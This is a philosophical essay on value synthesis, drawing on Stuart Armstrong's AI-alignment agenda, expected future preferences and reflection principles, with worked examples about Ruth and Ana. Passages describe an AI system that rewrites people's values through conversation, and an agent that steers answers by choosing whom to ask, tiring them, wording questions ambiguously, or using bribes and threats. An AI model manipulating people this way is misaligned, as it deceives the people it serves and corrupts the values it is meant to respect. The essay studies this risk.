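# Can a person's future preferences guide value synthesis if preferences can be manipulated?

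## What value synthesis is and why later preferences seem to matter

Value synthesis is the construction of one usable set of values from a person's many partial and conflicting preferences. Ruth, for example, is a thirty-five-year-old surgeon who has been offered a ten-year post abroad. She wants the post for the work and, she admits, for the standing it would bring her, though she wishes she cared less about standing. She also wants to live near her aging parents. Several older colleagues were once as ambitious as she is and no longer are, so she expects that at forty-five she will want a quieter life close to her family. Anyone trying to work out what would be good for Ruth by her own standards, including Ruth herself, has to deal with the conflict among her present preferences and decide how much her preferences at forty-five should count. The second task is awkward because those later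 preferences will depend partly on the people and events that influence her until then.

### The pieces: preferences, partial preferences, meta-preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". As an evaluation, it concerns what is worth having or doing. It is subjective because it belongs to some agent, so Ruth can prefer the post even if the post is worse by every outside measure. It is also comparative, unlike a plain desire, so Ruth can want the post without preferring it to ten years near her parents.

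Economists often mean something more complete by "preference." Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that preferences in economics are and ought to be total, meaning that they express a person's verdict once every consideration is in. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) replies to an earlier statement of that view and argues that economics needs no explicit definition of this kind. Ruth has only fragments of a total verdict, so the dispute does not yet matter to her case.

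Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these questions at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, calls the fragments partial preferences. A partial preference compares situations along one feature, other things equal, within a small mental model. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone on the way to the cinema who would rather bring a friend. The model contains the film, the person and whether the friend is there, and almost everything else could be different without affecting the judgement.

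Armstrong's post *Partial preferences and models* defines partial preferences formally. It divides the description of a world into a foreground y and a background z. A person partially prefers y₁ to y₂ if, for every z in the normal range, they judge the world made of y₁ and z to be better than the world made of y₂ and z. When someone is deciding whether to run or walk home, their tiredness and the looks from passers-by are in the foreground, and Sweden's GDP is in the background. The definition covers only the normal range because the person might well change pace if Sweden's GDP dropped to zero overnight. Armstrong later replaced this formalism with a more general one, a preorder, which is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked.

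Ruth would rather do interesting surgery than routine surgery, and she would rather live an hour from her parents than a flight away. These are partial preferences, and neither ranks the two lives she is choosing between. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as Ruth's wish to care less about standing, or about how to combine them, such as someone's view that her long-term aims should generally outweigh her cravings.

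### Armstrong's agenda

In June 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda on how to turn such fragments into a single ranking for a single person. He wrote it for AI safety, reasoning that a powerful AI system serving someone needs a workable account of what that person wants. A guardian, a doctor or Ruth herself would face most of the same problems. The agenda starts from four complaints about human values, each of which Armstrong had defined in *Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018).

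Values are *contradictory* when a person's firm opinions conflict, as when someone loves food and wants to be thin. They are *underdefined* when a person has no firm opinion and the answer varies with the wording of the question. Armstrong's post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* gives an example from 1950. When pollsters first asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed. When they first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union, which 90% favoured, agreement on the communist journalists rose to 73%. Most of these people presumably had a mild attachment to press freedom and a mild attachment to their country, and the first question brought one or the other to mind. As such attachments harden, underdefined values gradually become contradictory.

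Values are *changeable* because they shift with social pressure, new roles in life and new information. Armstrong suspects that people don't notice most of these shifts. Values are also *manipulable* because a capable agent can exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push them in a chosen direction.

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he considers underdefinition the hard problem and the other three relatively easy. As an example of underdefinition, suppose an elected leader starts to govern in an authoritarian way. A citizen could see this as tyranny, which people resist, or as ordinary democratic politics, in which people wait for the next election. It has features of both, and a citizen who has never considered such a case has no partial preference about it. Armstrong's ranking makes sense for his project but is less obviously right for Ruth. His remedy for manipulation was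 to limit an AI system's influence over the process it uses to learn a person's values, which does nothing about the colleagues, employers and friends who will be shaping Ruth's values for ten years.

Armstrong aims for a utility function for one person at one time, or over a short interval around that time. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks all outcomes without gaps or loops. Its appeal is stability. If someone prefers cherry pie to chocolate mousse, maple pie to cherry pie, and mousse to maple pie, the dessert she ends up with depends on the order of the offers. In the classic version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stamp collector with looped preferences pays ten cents for each swap, and after three swaps she has the stamp she began with and is thirty cents poorer. Armstrong concludes that people without a utility function lose value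 pointlessly and drift, and that they do better to settle on a decent one at the outset.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory, and that a single scale hides the possibility that some values have no common measure. Ruth, for example, may find that no amount of professional standing is equivalent to time with her parents. Armstrong answers that a complicated enough function can represent almost any pattern of preference, but he concedes that something may be lost in building it.

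The synthesis has two parts. The first is to find a person's partial preferences and how strongly the person holds them. Behaviour alone will not reveal them. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and degrees of rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd hypothesis that people systematically work against their own preferences. Armstrong therefore looks for preferences in people's mental models, and he counts only those that people form in ordinary situations or in reply to short, undisturbing questions.

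The second part combines the pieces. By default, Armstrong weights preferences about the world by their intensity and adds them up. He considers preferences about the kind of person one is more fragile, so he combines those with a smooth minimum, a formula whose result stays close to the lowest score. The choice of formula can decide the outcome. Suppose that going abroad scores 9 for Ruth as a surgeon and 1 for Ruth as a daughter, while staying scores 5 and 4. Addition favours going by 10 to 9, but a minimum favours staying by 4 to 1. Meta-preferences then adjust the weights, so Ruth's wish to care less about standing reduces its weight, and a strong enough meta-preference can replace the default formula. The person at the start has no veto over the result, since some of her preferences may rest on false beliefs, but Armstrong wants the process to respect her preferences as far as it can.

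### Why "construct" and not "discover"

Talking about discovering Ruth's values assumes that she already has a full ranking to be found. That may be true for some of the gaps in her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps by how many resolutions they have. A gap may have exactly one resolution, which reflection or better information would reveal. It may have several, with nothing about the person to determine which is correct. Or it may have none, as for someone who cannot say whether she would rather lose two particular acquaintances or one particular friend.

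Armstrong thinks that a great many gaps can be resolved in several ways, and that the people in the 1950 survey had no "real" opinion to find. Whoever fills such a gap makes a choice, and he insists in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* that this choice is not free of values. For example, somebody has to decide, probably while sober, whether people's drunken wants count among their true ones. In later work he called the general problem concept extrapolation. As he remarks in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a car in a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but under more drastic changes it can be quite unclear how a concept should carry over. Armstrong has since described the goal as constructing values that are "reasonable extensions" of human ones, which depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable".

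A critic in the discussion under Armstrong's *A theory of human values* objected that this approach assumes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people value. If there are such facts, a scheme that relies on each person's own meta-preferences, some of them terrible, could permanently lock in the wrong values. Armstrong replied that he would defer to a true morality if someone gave compelling reasons for it, but that he thinks this very unlikely. He aims for an adequate synthesis because he does not believe an optimal one exists. This disagreement affects how to regard Ruth's values at forty-five. She has had ten more years to discover moral facts if they exist, but if they don't, her later values may be just another construction from the same materials, and her greater age does not by itself make them better.

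### Three reasons to look ahead

Armstrong's function describes a person at one point in time, so a synthesis for Ruth at thirty-five covers what she wants now, including what she now wants for her later self, but not what she will come to want. Most people would find that omission strange in a ten-year decision.

People's preferences can change because they learn. A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post described valuing food above his weight until he got fat and had health problems, then reversing the order. He saw the change as a sensible response to evidence, not as something messy. Ruth has never lived abroad, but at forty-five she may know what it is like to hear about a parent's illness by telephone. Her preference would then rest on an experience she can only guess at today.

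People also regret their choices. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a device in his body that has settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he can receive $10,000 for advancing it one step, but he may never turn it back. No single step adds noticeable pain, so he has reason to accept each time, yet he can end in such agony that he would gladly give up the whole fortune to return to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the case as a puzzle about whether preferences must be free of loops, but it also shows that foreseeing regret can give him a reason to stop when his preferences about the next step do not. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong also allows for people who come to feel that their earlier values themselves were wrong.

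Later preferences also seem to matter because the later self lives with the result. If Ruth sells her house, moves, and lets her licence at home lapse, her forty-five-year-old self bears the consequences without having had a say. She has a stake in the decision even if she is no wiser or better informed than Ruth is now, much as a child has a stake in where the family lives.

### Evidence or authority

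These reasons support different uses of a later preference. One is to treat it as evidence about what the person values or what would be good for her, and weigh it with other evidence. The other, deference, is to let it settle the question, so that what she later wants is good for her because she later wants it.

Suppose that at forty-five Ruth says going abroad was a mistake and that she was miserable there, but her weekly diaries show that she was happy for nearly the whole time. Someone who treats her verdict as evidence will give it less weight because it conflicts with the diaries. Someone who defers to her verdict can't do this unless their rule of deference also requires accurate memory. Courts treat a person's last valid will in roughly the second way. It replaces the earlier ones because it is the last, and judges don't ask whether it was the wisest.

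Learning seems to support using later preferences only as evidence, since someone who has learned more is better informed but can still be wrong. The later self's stake in the decision looks more like a reason to give those preferences authority, although a stake usually entitles someone to a say in a decision, not full control of it. Regret could support either use, depending on whether one thinks it reveals that the choice was a mistake or makes it one. Armstrong's scheme allows later preferences to be used as evidence, since someone with a good theory of how people change could infer what Ruth wanted at thirty-five from her later preferences.

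### Which future preference?

"What Ruth will want" is also ambiguous. It may mean the preference she will in fact have at forty-five, which anyone today can only predict. It may mean a preference she would have under some condition. *A theory of human values* illustrates the difference with Mrs X, who walks past a restaurant and wants sushi, and Mr Y, who takes another street but would have wanted sushi had he passed. Future preferences can be conditional in the same way, and the condition may be likely (if she has children), unlikely, or impossible for anyone to meet (if she had thought through every argument). Finally, it may mean her expected future preferences, the average of all the preferences she might come to have, weighted by their probability. If each possible later self i has probability pᵢ and prefers an option x with strength uᵢ(x), the average is the sum of pᵢ × uᵢ(x) over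 all i.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these can differ. Say there is a 50% chance that Ruth has children by forty-five and then prefers home to abroad with strength 6. There is a 30% chance that she has none, thrives in her career and prefers abroad with strength 8. In the remaining 20%, she has left surgery and prefers home with strength 1. The best single prediction is a clear preference for home. Her preference conditional on thriving without children is a strong one for abroad. The average is 0.5 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.8 in favour of home. This weak preference is close to the one she has in the least likely case and far from those in the other two.

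The sum works only if a strength of 6 means the same for a mother at home as for a surgeon in mid-career, which is Armstrong's problem of weights applied across time. The sum is also sensitive to the probabilities. If ten percentage points move from the first possibility to the second, the average becomes 0.6 in favour of abroad, though no possible Ruth has changed her mind. Ruth's own decision could shift the probabilities that far, since people who take demanding posts abroad may be less likely to start families, and so could an employer who wanted her to go.

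## The argument that a future self could want anything

An employer could do more than shift the odds among Ruth's possible futures. With enough pressure, the employer could give her a preference that none of those futures contains. Pressure here means any influence that changes what a person wants, from conversation and the approval of friends to drugs and brain surgery. Armstrong remarks that in the right situation people will endorse or reject almost anything, and he mentions the drugs and the surgery as a last resort if nothing else works. That is why his synthesis leaves out preferences that appear only in such situations. His remark also supports an argument against deference:

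1. For almost any preference, some pressure would cause a given person to have it.
2. The person, once changed, would endorse that preference.
3. A rule of deference counts as good whatever the later self endorses, so the rule takes its content from whichever pressure occurs.
4. The rule by itself therefore excludes nothing. For almost any outcome, some course of events would lead the rule to count that outcome as good for the person.

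The words "by itself" limit the conclusion. A defender of deference can add a condition, such as requiring the later self to be well informed, and the argument doesn't apply to the amended rule. It does imply that only the added condition would rule out any of the later self's possible preferences.

### How much pressure can produce

The first premise claims much more than the familiar observation that people's values change. Ammann (2023) defends that observation in *1. Premise one*, arguing that nobody is born with an opinion on everything they will meet, so people have to form new values when they meet something new. Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone another way. For example, a child who hates violence might grow into a pacifist, or into an adult who thinks only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran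 similarly say that people construct preferences through interaction, particularly with technologies that adapt to them.

None of this shows that the same child could just as easily come to love cruelty. To claim that a person could be made to hold almost any preference, Armstrong has to rely on the drugs and the surgery, and nobody knows which operation would produce which political opinion. But the argument doesn't require so broad a claim. If pressure could push a person to either side of the questions that a synthesis has to settle, such as whether Ruth should go or stay, then deferring to the person's future preferences gives no fixed answer to those questions, even if some bizarre preferences can't be produced.

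One objection is that only shallow preferences change. Ammann considers Garry, who sets out to appreciate poetry and succeeds. Perhaps he valued pleasure all along and has found a new source of it. A commenter on Armstrong's post *New circumstances, new values?* similarly said that different situations interact differently with the same core values. This may well be true of many changes, but it offers little protection against pressure. A core value as general as pleasure is compatible with a life of poetry, gambling or obedience to a guru, so it could stay constant while pressure changed everything that a synthesis has to decide. A more specific core value would rule out more of these changes. Another commenter proposed a strong and consistent preference for not losing one's agency, except where the loss serves one's long-term values. Anyone relying on this preference would have to show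 that pressure can't change it or lead a person to accept the exceptions.

The second premise is too strong. A drug can make someone crave it without making them approve of the craving, and many addicts wish they didn't have theirs. But pressure can also change what people endorse, so anyone who wants a later self's approval can try to produce both the preference and the endorsement.

*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) describes a case that shows this needs no exotic technology. The writer A. J. Liebling reported that an old clown of the Fratellini family had blessed his father on French television for breaking his legs as a child, because it gave him a comical walk. Suppose the father had reasoned beforehand that his son would one day be glad of it. His prediction would have been correct, but Howard thinks that breaking the boy's legs would obviously still have been wrong.

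Howard argues that the father errs by considering only the attitudes that would follow from one course of action and ignoring those that would follow from the alternatives. If he had left the boy's legs alone, the boy would presumably have grown up glad of that instead. A rule that permits whatever the son will later be glad of therefore permits both choices, so it cannot help the father decide between them. Howard still thinks predicted attitudes can help justify what people do on behalf of others, but only when those people consider the attitudes in all the relevant possible futures.

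Perhaps pressure can change someone so much that they are no longer the same person, in which case Ruth has no reason to defer to whoever wakes up after the operation. This is plausible for radical brain surgery, but much less so for a change that leaves her memories, habits and friendships as they were.

### The ten-minute conversation

In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asks whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with you. Most people would say no, and most legal systems would allow it. He then asks about brainwashing people until they will obey any order and betray all their former ideals, which most people think is bad. Finally, he asks what to say if the conversation *is* the brainwashing.

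When he wrote this, he thought that no human could rewrite most other people's goals in ten minutes of talk, but that an AI system might be able to. He noted that people have fallen in love in less time, and that nobody knows how hard it is to make that happen on purpose. A commenter replied that falling in love depends on smell, movement and touch, which an AI limited to words can't use. The response was that nobody really knows, but that some interactions that now look perfectly fine would very probably let an AI manipulate people far more effectively than any human could.

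Even if no such conversation ever takes place, the example shows that banning obviously discrediting methods, such as surgery and drugs, and deferring to whatever self emerges from the rest wouldn't solve the problem, because the ban would still allow the conversation. Asking people in advance whether they approve doesn't solve it either. They approve of conversations with strangers, but their approval presumably depends on what such conversations have done so far, and Armstrong thinks it will be hard to work out how much of it would survive a full understanding of the consequences.

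People's present values may even support the change. In *Conditional meta-preferences*, Armstrong notes that many meta-preferences are conditional. One person may want to adopt a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it. Another may want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but drop it if most of their friends do. A skilled talker can meet the first condition, and anyone able to influence a group of friends can meet the second. Each person would then have changed in a way they had earlier approved in general terms, without having this particular change in mind.

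### Several ways to become poor

The third premise says that a later preference depends on the pressure that happens to come before it. Armstrong has a case in which this happens without a manipulator. Imagine a person who has money. If this person were poor, they would in fact put spending ahead of saving. They now believe that they would put saving first. (They might also believe that they would ask their personal accountant for advice, but Armstrong sets that aside as a plain mistake about what being poor is like.)

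Armstrong argues that the person doesn't have the preference for spending now and may never have it. This counts against treating it as their genuine preference, even though it is what they would want once they knew poverty at first hand. Even if they were certain to become poor, what they then wanted might depend on whether medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment had ruined them. One can imagine illness leaving them anxious to keep something in reserve, and a bad investment leaving them either frightened of risk or desperate to win the money back. "What this person will want when poor" may therefore have no single answer, even if they end up equally poor in each case. An agent with enough control over the person's life could also choose how they became poor, and so influence what they wanted.

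Relying on the present judgement also has a drawback. The person may later be poor and furious that the ideas about poverty they held when they were richer still bind them. Armstrong wants a synthesis that gives an acceptable result whichever of the two preferences it favours, and he doesn't say which it should favour.

A defender of deference could answer that what many good rules require depends on circumstances. "Give people a drink when they are thirsty" has different consequences depending on what made them thirsty, but nobody thinks the rule is empty for that reason. If a bar puts out salted peanuts to sell more beer, a glass of water is still good for its thirsty customers. Similarly, if somebody has manipulated a woman into wanting a quiet life, it may now be right to let her have one. I think this reply works for choices made after the change, but not for choices made before it,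 when the preference does not yet exist and someone is citing it as a reason to create it, just as the bar can't justify the peanuts by how much its customers will enjoy the beer.

### From what she could want to what she will probably want

The argument so far concerns what people could want. A defender of deference can reply that the proposal was to follow a person's expected future preferences, not to obey every possible later self. Under that proposal, a preference that only brain surgery would produce counts for almost nothing.

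Ana, for example, wants her doctors to tell her bad news plainly, even when it upsets her. If she divides ten points between candour and comfort, she gives candour 10 and comfort 0, or (10, 0). Someone must write instructions now for her medical care in ten years' time, and decides to base them on her expected preferences at that point. In the ordinary course of life, there is an 80% chance that she will still be at (10, 0) and a 20% chance that illness and age will have moved her to (4, 6). Her expected points are 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 for candour and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for comfort, so the instructions should tell her doctors to be candid. This agrees with what she wants today, with a small allowance for the chance that she will come to want more comfort.

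A chain of clinics that prefers to keep bad news from its patients now sends a campaigner to Ana. He relies on repetition and agreeable company, and he tells her nothing she doesn't already know. He has a 0.7 chance of success, in which case she will give candour 0 points and comfort 10. Otherwise her preferences will develop as they would have without him. Her expected points for candour fall to 0.3 × 8.8, or 2.64, and those for comfort rise to 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 10, or 7.36. Her instructions should now be for doctors to spare her feelings, even before the campaigner has spoken to her, because the forecast already includes his influence.

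His success rate could be lower than 0.7 and still flip the ranking. If his chance of success is q, candour has 8.8 × (1 − q) points and comfort has 1.2 + 8.8q, so the two are equal when q is 7.6/17.6, or about 43%. Above that, comfort ranks above candour, even though Ana has learned no new fact and may still be at (10, 0) when someone writes the instructions.

The threshold depends on how strong a preference the campaigner can produce. If he could only move Ana to (4, 6), he would need to succeed about 79% of the time. If the scale had no upper limit and he could turn her into a fanatic who gave comfort 100 points, a success rate of about 7% would be enough. So weighting by probability protects against unlikely preferences only if something also limits their intensity. In Ana's case the fixed total of ten points does this, but a method that uses people's intensities without rescaling them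 would need some other limit.

Suppose a rival campaigner promotes candour. The man from the clinics succeeds with probability 0.45, the rival moves Ana's preferences to (10, 0) with probability 0.2, and her preferences develop through ordinary life with probability 0.35. Candour then wins by 5.08 to 4.92. Ana keeps the result she wants today, but only because somebody paid for a second campaign.

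### Telling learning from steering

What seems wrong with the campaign is that it moves Ana's preferences in a direction that everyone can predict, without teaching her anything. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives a formal version of this thought. His subject is an artificial agent that is unsure which values are correct and learns about them as it goes. He starts from a fact about probability. Before someone makes an observation o, the average of their possible later probabilities for a hypothesis h is

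P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not o) × P(not o) = P(h),

which is the probability they have already. Evidence can move them a long way, but they can't expect it to move them in a particular direction, since they would then have reason to move now. Armstrong asks the same of values. Whatever the agent does, the expected later probability that a given value is correct must equal its present probability. He calls this "conservation of expected ethics".

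If Ana's points represent her confidence that candour should govern her care, the campaign clearly fails this test, but so does ordinary life. She gives candour all ten points today, yet even without the campaign she expects to give it 8.8 on average later. Either she should already be a little less confident, or some of the changes that age and illness will cause in her are not learning, and the test can't show which.

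Steering can also pass the test. Suppose Ana's brother divides his points equally between candour and comfort, and the clinics can lead him to want whichever policy turns out to be cheaper for them. If each policy is equally likely to be cheaper, his expected points stay at (5, 5) until the costs are known, even though those costs will then determine his preference. Armstrong found the same problem with an agent that expects to hear that the moral option is whichever one is harder to carry out. He therefore strengthened the condition so that the expectation must stay the same given any fact, including, in the brother's case, which policy is cheaper.

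### When every preference is equally likely

An average that ignores probabilities and weights every possible preference equally, to prevent the campaigner from influencing it, can fail to rank the options. If Ana is as likely to end at (0, 10) as at (10, 0), her expected points are (5, 5). If each possible preference has an equally likely opposite, the positive and negative terms cancel and all options score zero. The first premise makes this a danger for any average over what a person *could* want, because the more preferences pressure can produce, the closer such an average may come to scoring all options equally.

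Real people are not so evenly balanced. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong considers how a person would answer short questions about unfamiliar matters. He expects the answers to conflict depending on the wording, the timing and who is asking, but not to be completely random, and the pattern of conflict is itself informative.

Someone still has to decide which answers to average and how to weight them. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines repeatedly asking a person what they would pay for a small violin. The answers are scattered around a mean of about 5.5. They differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change when the person is told, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. There are fewer evening answers, so giving them extra weight to correct for this raises the mean a little. One could also ask whether the evening self represents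 the person better than the morning self, or whether the liking for handmade things is a real preference or a passing feeling. Knowing the mean doesn't settle these questions, and Armstrong would look to the person's meta-preferences for help.

### Rare pressure and people who gain from it

If extreme pressure is rare, expected preferences are a fairly good answer to the original argument. If the campaigner has a 1% chance of success, Ana's expectation moves only from (8.8, 1.2) to about (8.7, 1.3). Most people will never meet anyone who tries to reverse their values, and most attempts presumably fail. A 43% success rate would be very high for a campaign against a firm conviction, and it is an empirical question how close real persuasion comes to that.

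But the probability of pressure may depend on the rule. The clinics have little reason to spend money on changing Ana's preferences while nobody acts on forecasts of them. Once her standing instructions follow those forecasts, the clinics gain from every point by which they shift them. Past experience is a poor guide to how often people would face this kind of pressure under the rule, because it comes largely from conditions in which nobody stood to gain so directly.

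The pressure also need not look extreme, and counting cases of brainwashing would miss nearly all of the methods Armstrong describes. He considers an agent that learns its values by asking people questions, and lists ways it could get the answers it wants. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, use ambiguous wording, or pick the hypothetical case that draws the reaction it wants. He lists bribes and threats only as more extreme measures.

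Harmful pressure can also be unintentional. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai compares human values with machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs that are designed to fool them or unlike those they learned from. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to lack similar faults. Even a well-meaning AI system might trigger them, for example by giving people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. Nobody would have set out to produce the resulting preferences, but people may endorse them just as firmly.

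### Where nobody is steering

Suppose no campaigner exists and nothing unusual is going to happen to Ana. Pressure could still make her want almost anything, but that now matters little in her case. People sensibly trust a thermometer on a wall, even though it would give a misleading reading if held over a candle. Ana's expected preferences, at (8.8, 1.2), are a reasonable forecast of what she will want, and whoever writes her instructions can treat them as evidence about what would suit her.

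Evidence about a person's future preferences is worth using because people misjudge their own later tastes. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes they will want apples again. He takes this to be a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time rather than at a single moment, and the possibility of manipulation does not weaken that argument.

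Treating Ana's later preference as an authority is harder to defend, even without a manipulator. Someone who becomes poor through illness may want different things from someone who becomes poor through a bad investment, and anyone who defers to those preferences must accept that different things are good for the two people merely because they became poor in different ways. Some people will find that arbitrary. But Ana's present love of candour also depends on her history. Perhaps her parents hid things from her, and with other parents she might have valued comfort. If an accidental history discredits a preference, it discredits her present one as well as whatever she comes to want at sixty.

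The manipulability argument therefore gives no general reason to prefer present values to later ones, but it does point to one difference between them. Whatever shaped Ana's present values has already happened. A clinic that learns today how someone will write her instructions can no longer change what she valued this morning, but it still has ten years to influence what she will want when the instructions take effect.

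## The case for deferring to what one will later want

If a clinic has ten years to influence Ana, there is reason to be wary of her later preferences, but hardly anyone concludes that later preferences don't matter. People in their thirties pay into pensions to satisfy wants they don't yet have. Some philosophers' explanations of why this is sensible lead to a strong form of deference, in which a rational person already wants what she expects to want later.

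### Nagel on future reasons

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that if a person will have a reason to do something later, she has a reason to prepare for it now. If Ruth takes the post abroad, she will have a reason next year to speak the local language. On Nagel's view, she has a reason to start lessons now, even if they don't appeal to her. Someone who saw no such reason would be treating the present as the only real time, when the other stages of her life are just as real.

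The rival view, Humeanism, holds that a person has a reason to do something only if it would satisfy, or help satisfy, a desire she has now. Nagel's counterexample is a person who now wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow but will have lost the desire by then. Buying the persimmon looks irrational, yet a Humean seems committed to saying she has a reason to buy it. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that Humeanism, correctly understood, can account both for prudence and for acting on present desires about the future. Derek Parfit made a related objection that subjectivists, who derive reasons from what people want, can't explain why future reasons have authority now. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer thinks Parfit is only partly right but agrees that future reasons sometimes have that authority.

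Nagel's argument gives Ruth grounds to consider what she will later want, but it leaves open which of her later desires give her reasons. She will need the language because of where she lives and works, but a craving that somebody has implanted in her may give her no reason to act, even while she has it. Deferring to her later desires requires a principle that leads from the later desire itself to the present one.

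### The reflection principle for beliefs

Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of this form for beliefs in 1984. As Briggs (2009) states it in *Distorted Reflection*, it is

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

Cr₀ is a person's present credence (her confidence on a scale from 0 to 1), and Cr₁ is her credence at some later time. Supposing she will later believe A to degree r, she should believe it to degree r now. If she doesn't know what she will believe, she should average the credences she might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A woman who thinks it equally likely that tomorrow she will be 0.9 or 0.5 confident of getting a job should be 0.7 confident today. The equation behind Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics has the same form, but it describes changes that come from evidence, while van Fraassen's principle covers changes of belief from any cause.

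His argument for it is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together guarantee her a loss. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that by tomorrow she will be 80% confident that her team will win the cup. She also thinks that the team would still be only 50% likely to win if she became that confident. Today she sells a bookmaker, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if the team wins, and they agree to cancel the sale if she doesn't reach 80%. If she does reach it, she will buy the ticket back for $80, which will then seem a fair price, and lose $30. They also make an even bet that pays her $15 if she reaches 80% and costs her $15 if she doesn't, so she loses $15 overall in either case.

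### The same principle for desires

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, carried the idea over to desires. Taking his cue from Piaf's song about regretting nothing, he suggested that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He wrote the principle for beliefs as Crₜ₁(X) = Eₜ₁(Crₜ₂(X)), and gave desire reflection the matching form

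Desₜ₁(X) = Eₜ₁(Desₜ₂(X)).

Des is how strongly the person desires X, all things considered, and Eₜ₁ is her expectation at the earlier time. The equation makes sense only if one can compare a desire's strength at different times. Arntzenius takes no stand on whether that is possible, and asks only that some permissible assignment of numbers make the equation true for every pair of times.

Desire reflection allows for foreseeable changes of taste. A person can prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. She violates the principle only if she wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch.

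The argument against violations is again that they can lose a person money. In Arntzenius's example, a stall outside someone's door supplies orange juice every morning by default. Today she would pay ten cents to get coffee instead on the day after tomorrow, but she knows that tomorrow she will pay ten cents to switch back. The merchant collects twenty cents and gives her the juice she would have had anyway. Arntzenius admits that she could see this coming and refuse the first switch, but he still finds such foreseeable reversals "deeply worrying" and compares them to preferences that run in a loop.

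Perhaps they should worry Ruth less. Two flatmates, one fond of coffee and the other of juice, could lose the same twenty cents by taking turns to change the order, and neither would be irrational. Ruth at thirty-five and Ruth at forty-five may be more like the flatmates than like someone with looped preferences. Briggs objects to a similar comparison about beliefs, because people who had no more in common with their later selves than with strangers couldn't reason or plan. But Briggs asks only that people not adopt policies for changing their minds that look senseless to them now, and Ruth can meet that standard without wanting today what she will want in ten years.

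### A weaker version

Arntzenius doesn't need the full principle, only weak desire reflection, which says that updating on evidence must never by itself lead you to violate the full one. He asks you to imagine a friend who started with the same beliefs and utilities as you and has since learned something. The friend isn't allowed to tell you what they learned and can only advise you what to do. Surely you should take the advice. A future self who differs from you only in having learned more is in the friend's position, so your present desires should equal the average of the desires she may turn out to have.

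The blog post *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that desire reflection follows from belief reflection when the only change is rational learning. Suppose Ruth knows that after visiting the hospital abroad she will value the job at 7, as a rational response to whatever she learns there. Some possible findings would, by her current standards, make the job worth 7. She knows she will become certain that one of these findings is true, so by belief reflection she should already be certain of that. If one of them is true, the job is worth 7 to her, so she should value it at 7 today.

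Even the weak principle is disputed, because it conflicts with evidential decision theory, under which people should rate an act by how well things are likely to go given that they do it. In a version of Newcomb's puzzle, box B always holds $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in box A if he expects you to take only that box, and nothing if he expects you to take both. Under the evidential theory, taking A alone is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. Yet you know that if you looked inside box A, you would value taking both at a dollar more than taking A alone, whatever you saw. Arntzenius counts this conflict against the theory, but a defender of the theory could count it against the principle instead. Ruth can ignore the dispute, because nobody has arranged her future according to a prediction of her choice.

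### When the later self is no expert

The friend's advice is worth taking because the friend knows more. Christensen's (1991) *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* critically examines van Fraassen's reflection principle. His best-known counterexample, which Briggs retells, is a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, the principle requires you to be 99% confident now. That confidence would be unwarranted, because taking the drug is no evidence that you can fly.

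Defenders of the principle generally accept some restriction on it. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that the critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads the original principle as being about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. Briggs states the restriction exactly, saying that a person should obey the principle if she is certain that she will update as her present conditional credences prescribe and that the evidence she updates on will be true.

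Few people can be certain of either, so Briggs adds a formula for imperfect trust:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Dᵣ is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed the credence that her later evidence will support. In the LSQ case, if no evidence she might get would justify such confidence, the correction cancels the drug's effect and she keeps the credence she has today. Other cases call for a smaller correction. Your friend Persi, a magician, can talk you into complete certainty that a coin has landed heads. You are 90% sure that he knows how it landed, and if he doesn't, he is guessing. If he convinces you, the probability of heads is 0.9 plus half of the remaining 0.1, or 0.95. Dᵣ is therefore 0.05, so you should trust your later self almost completely.

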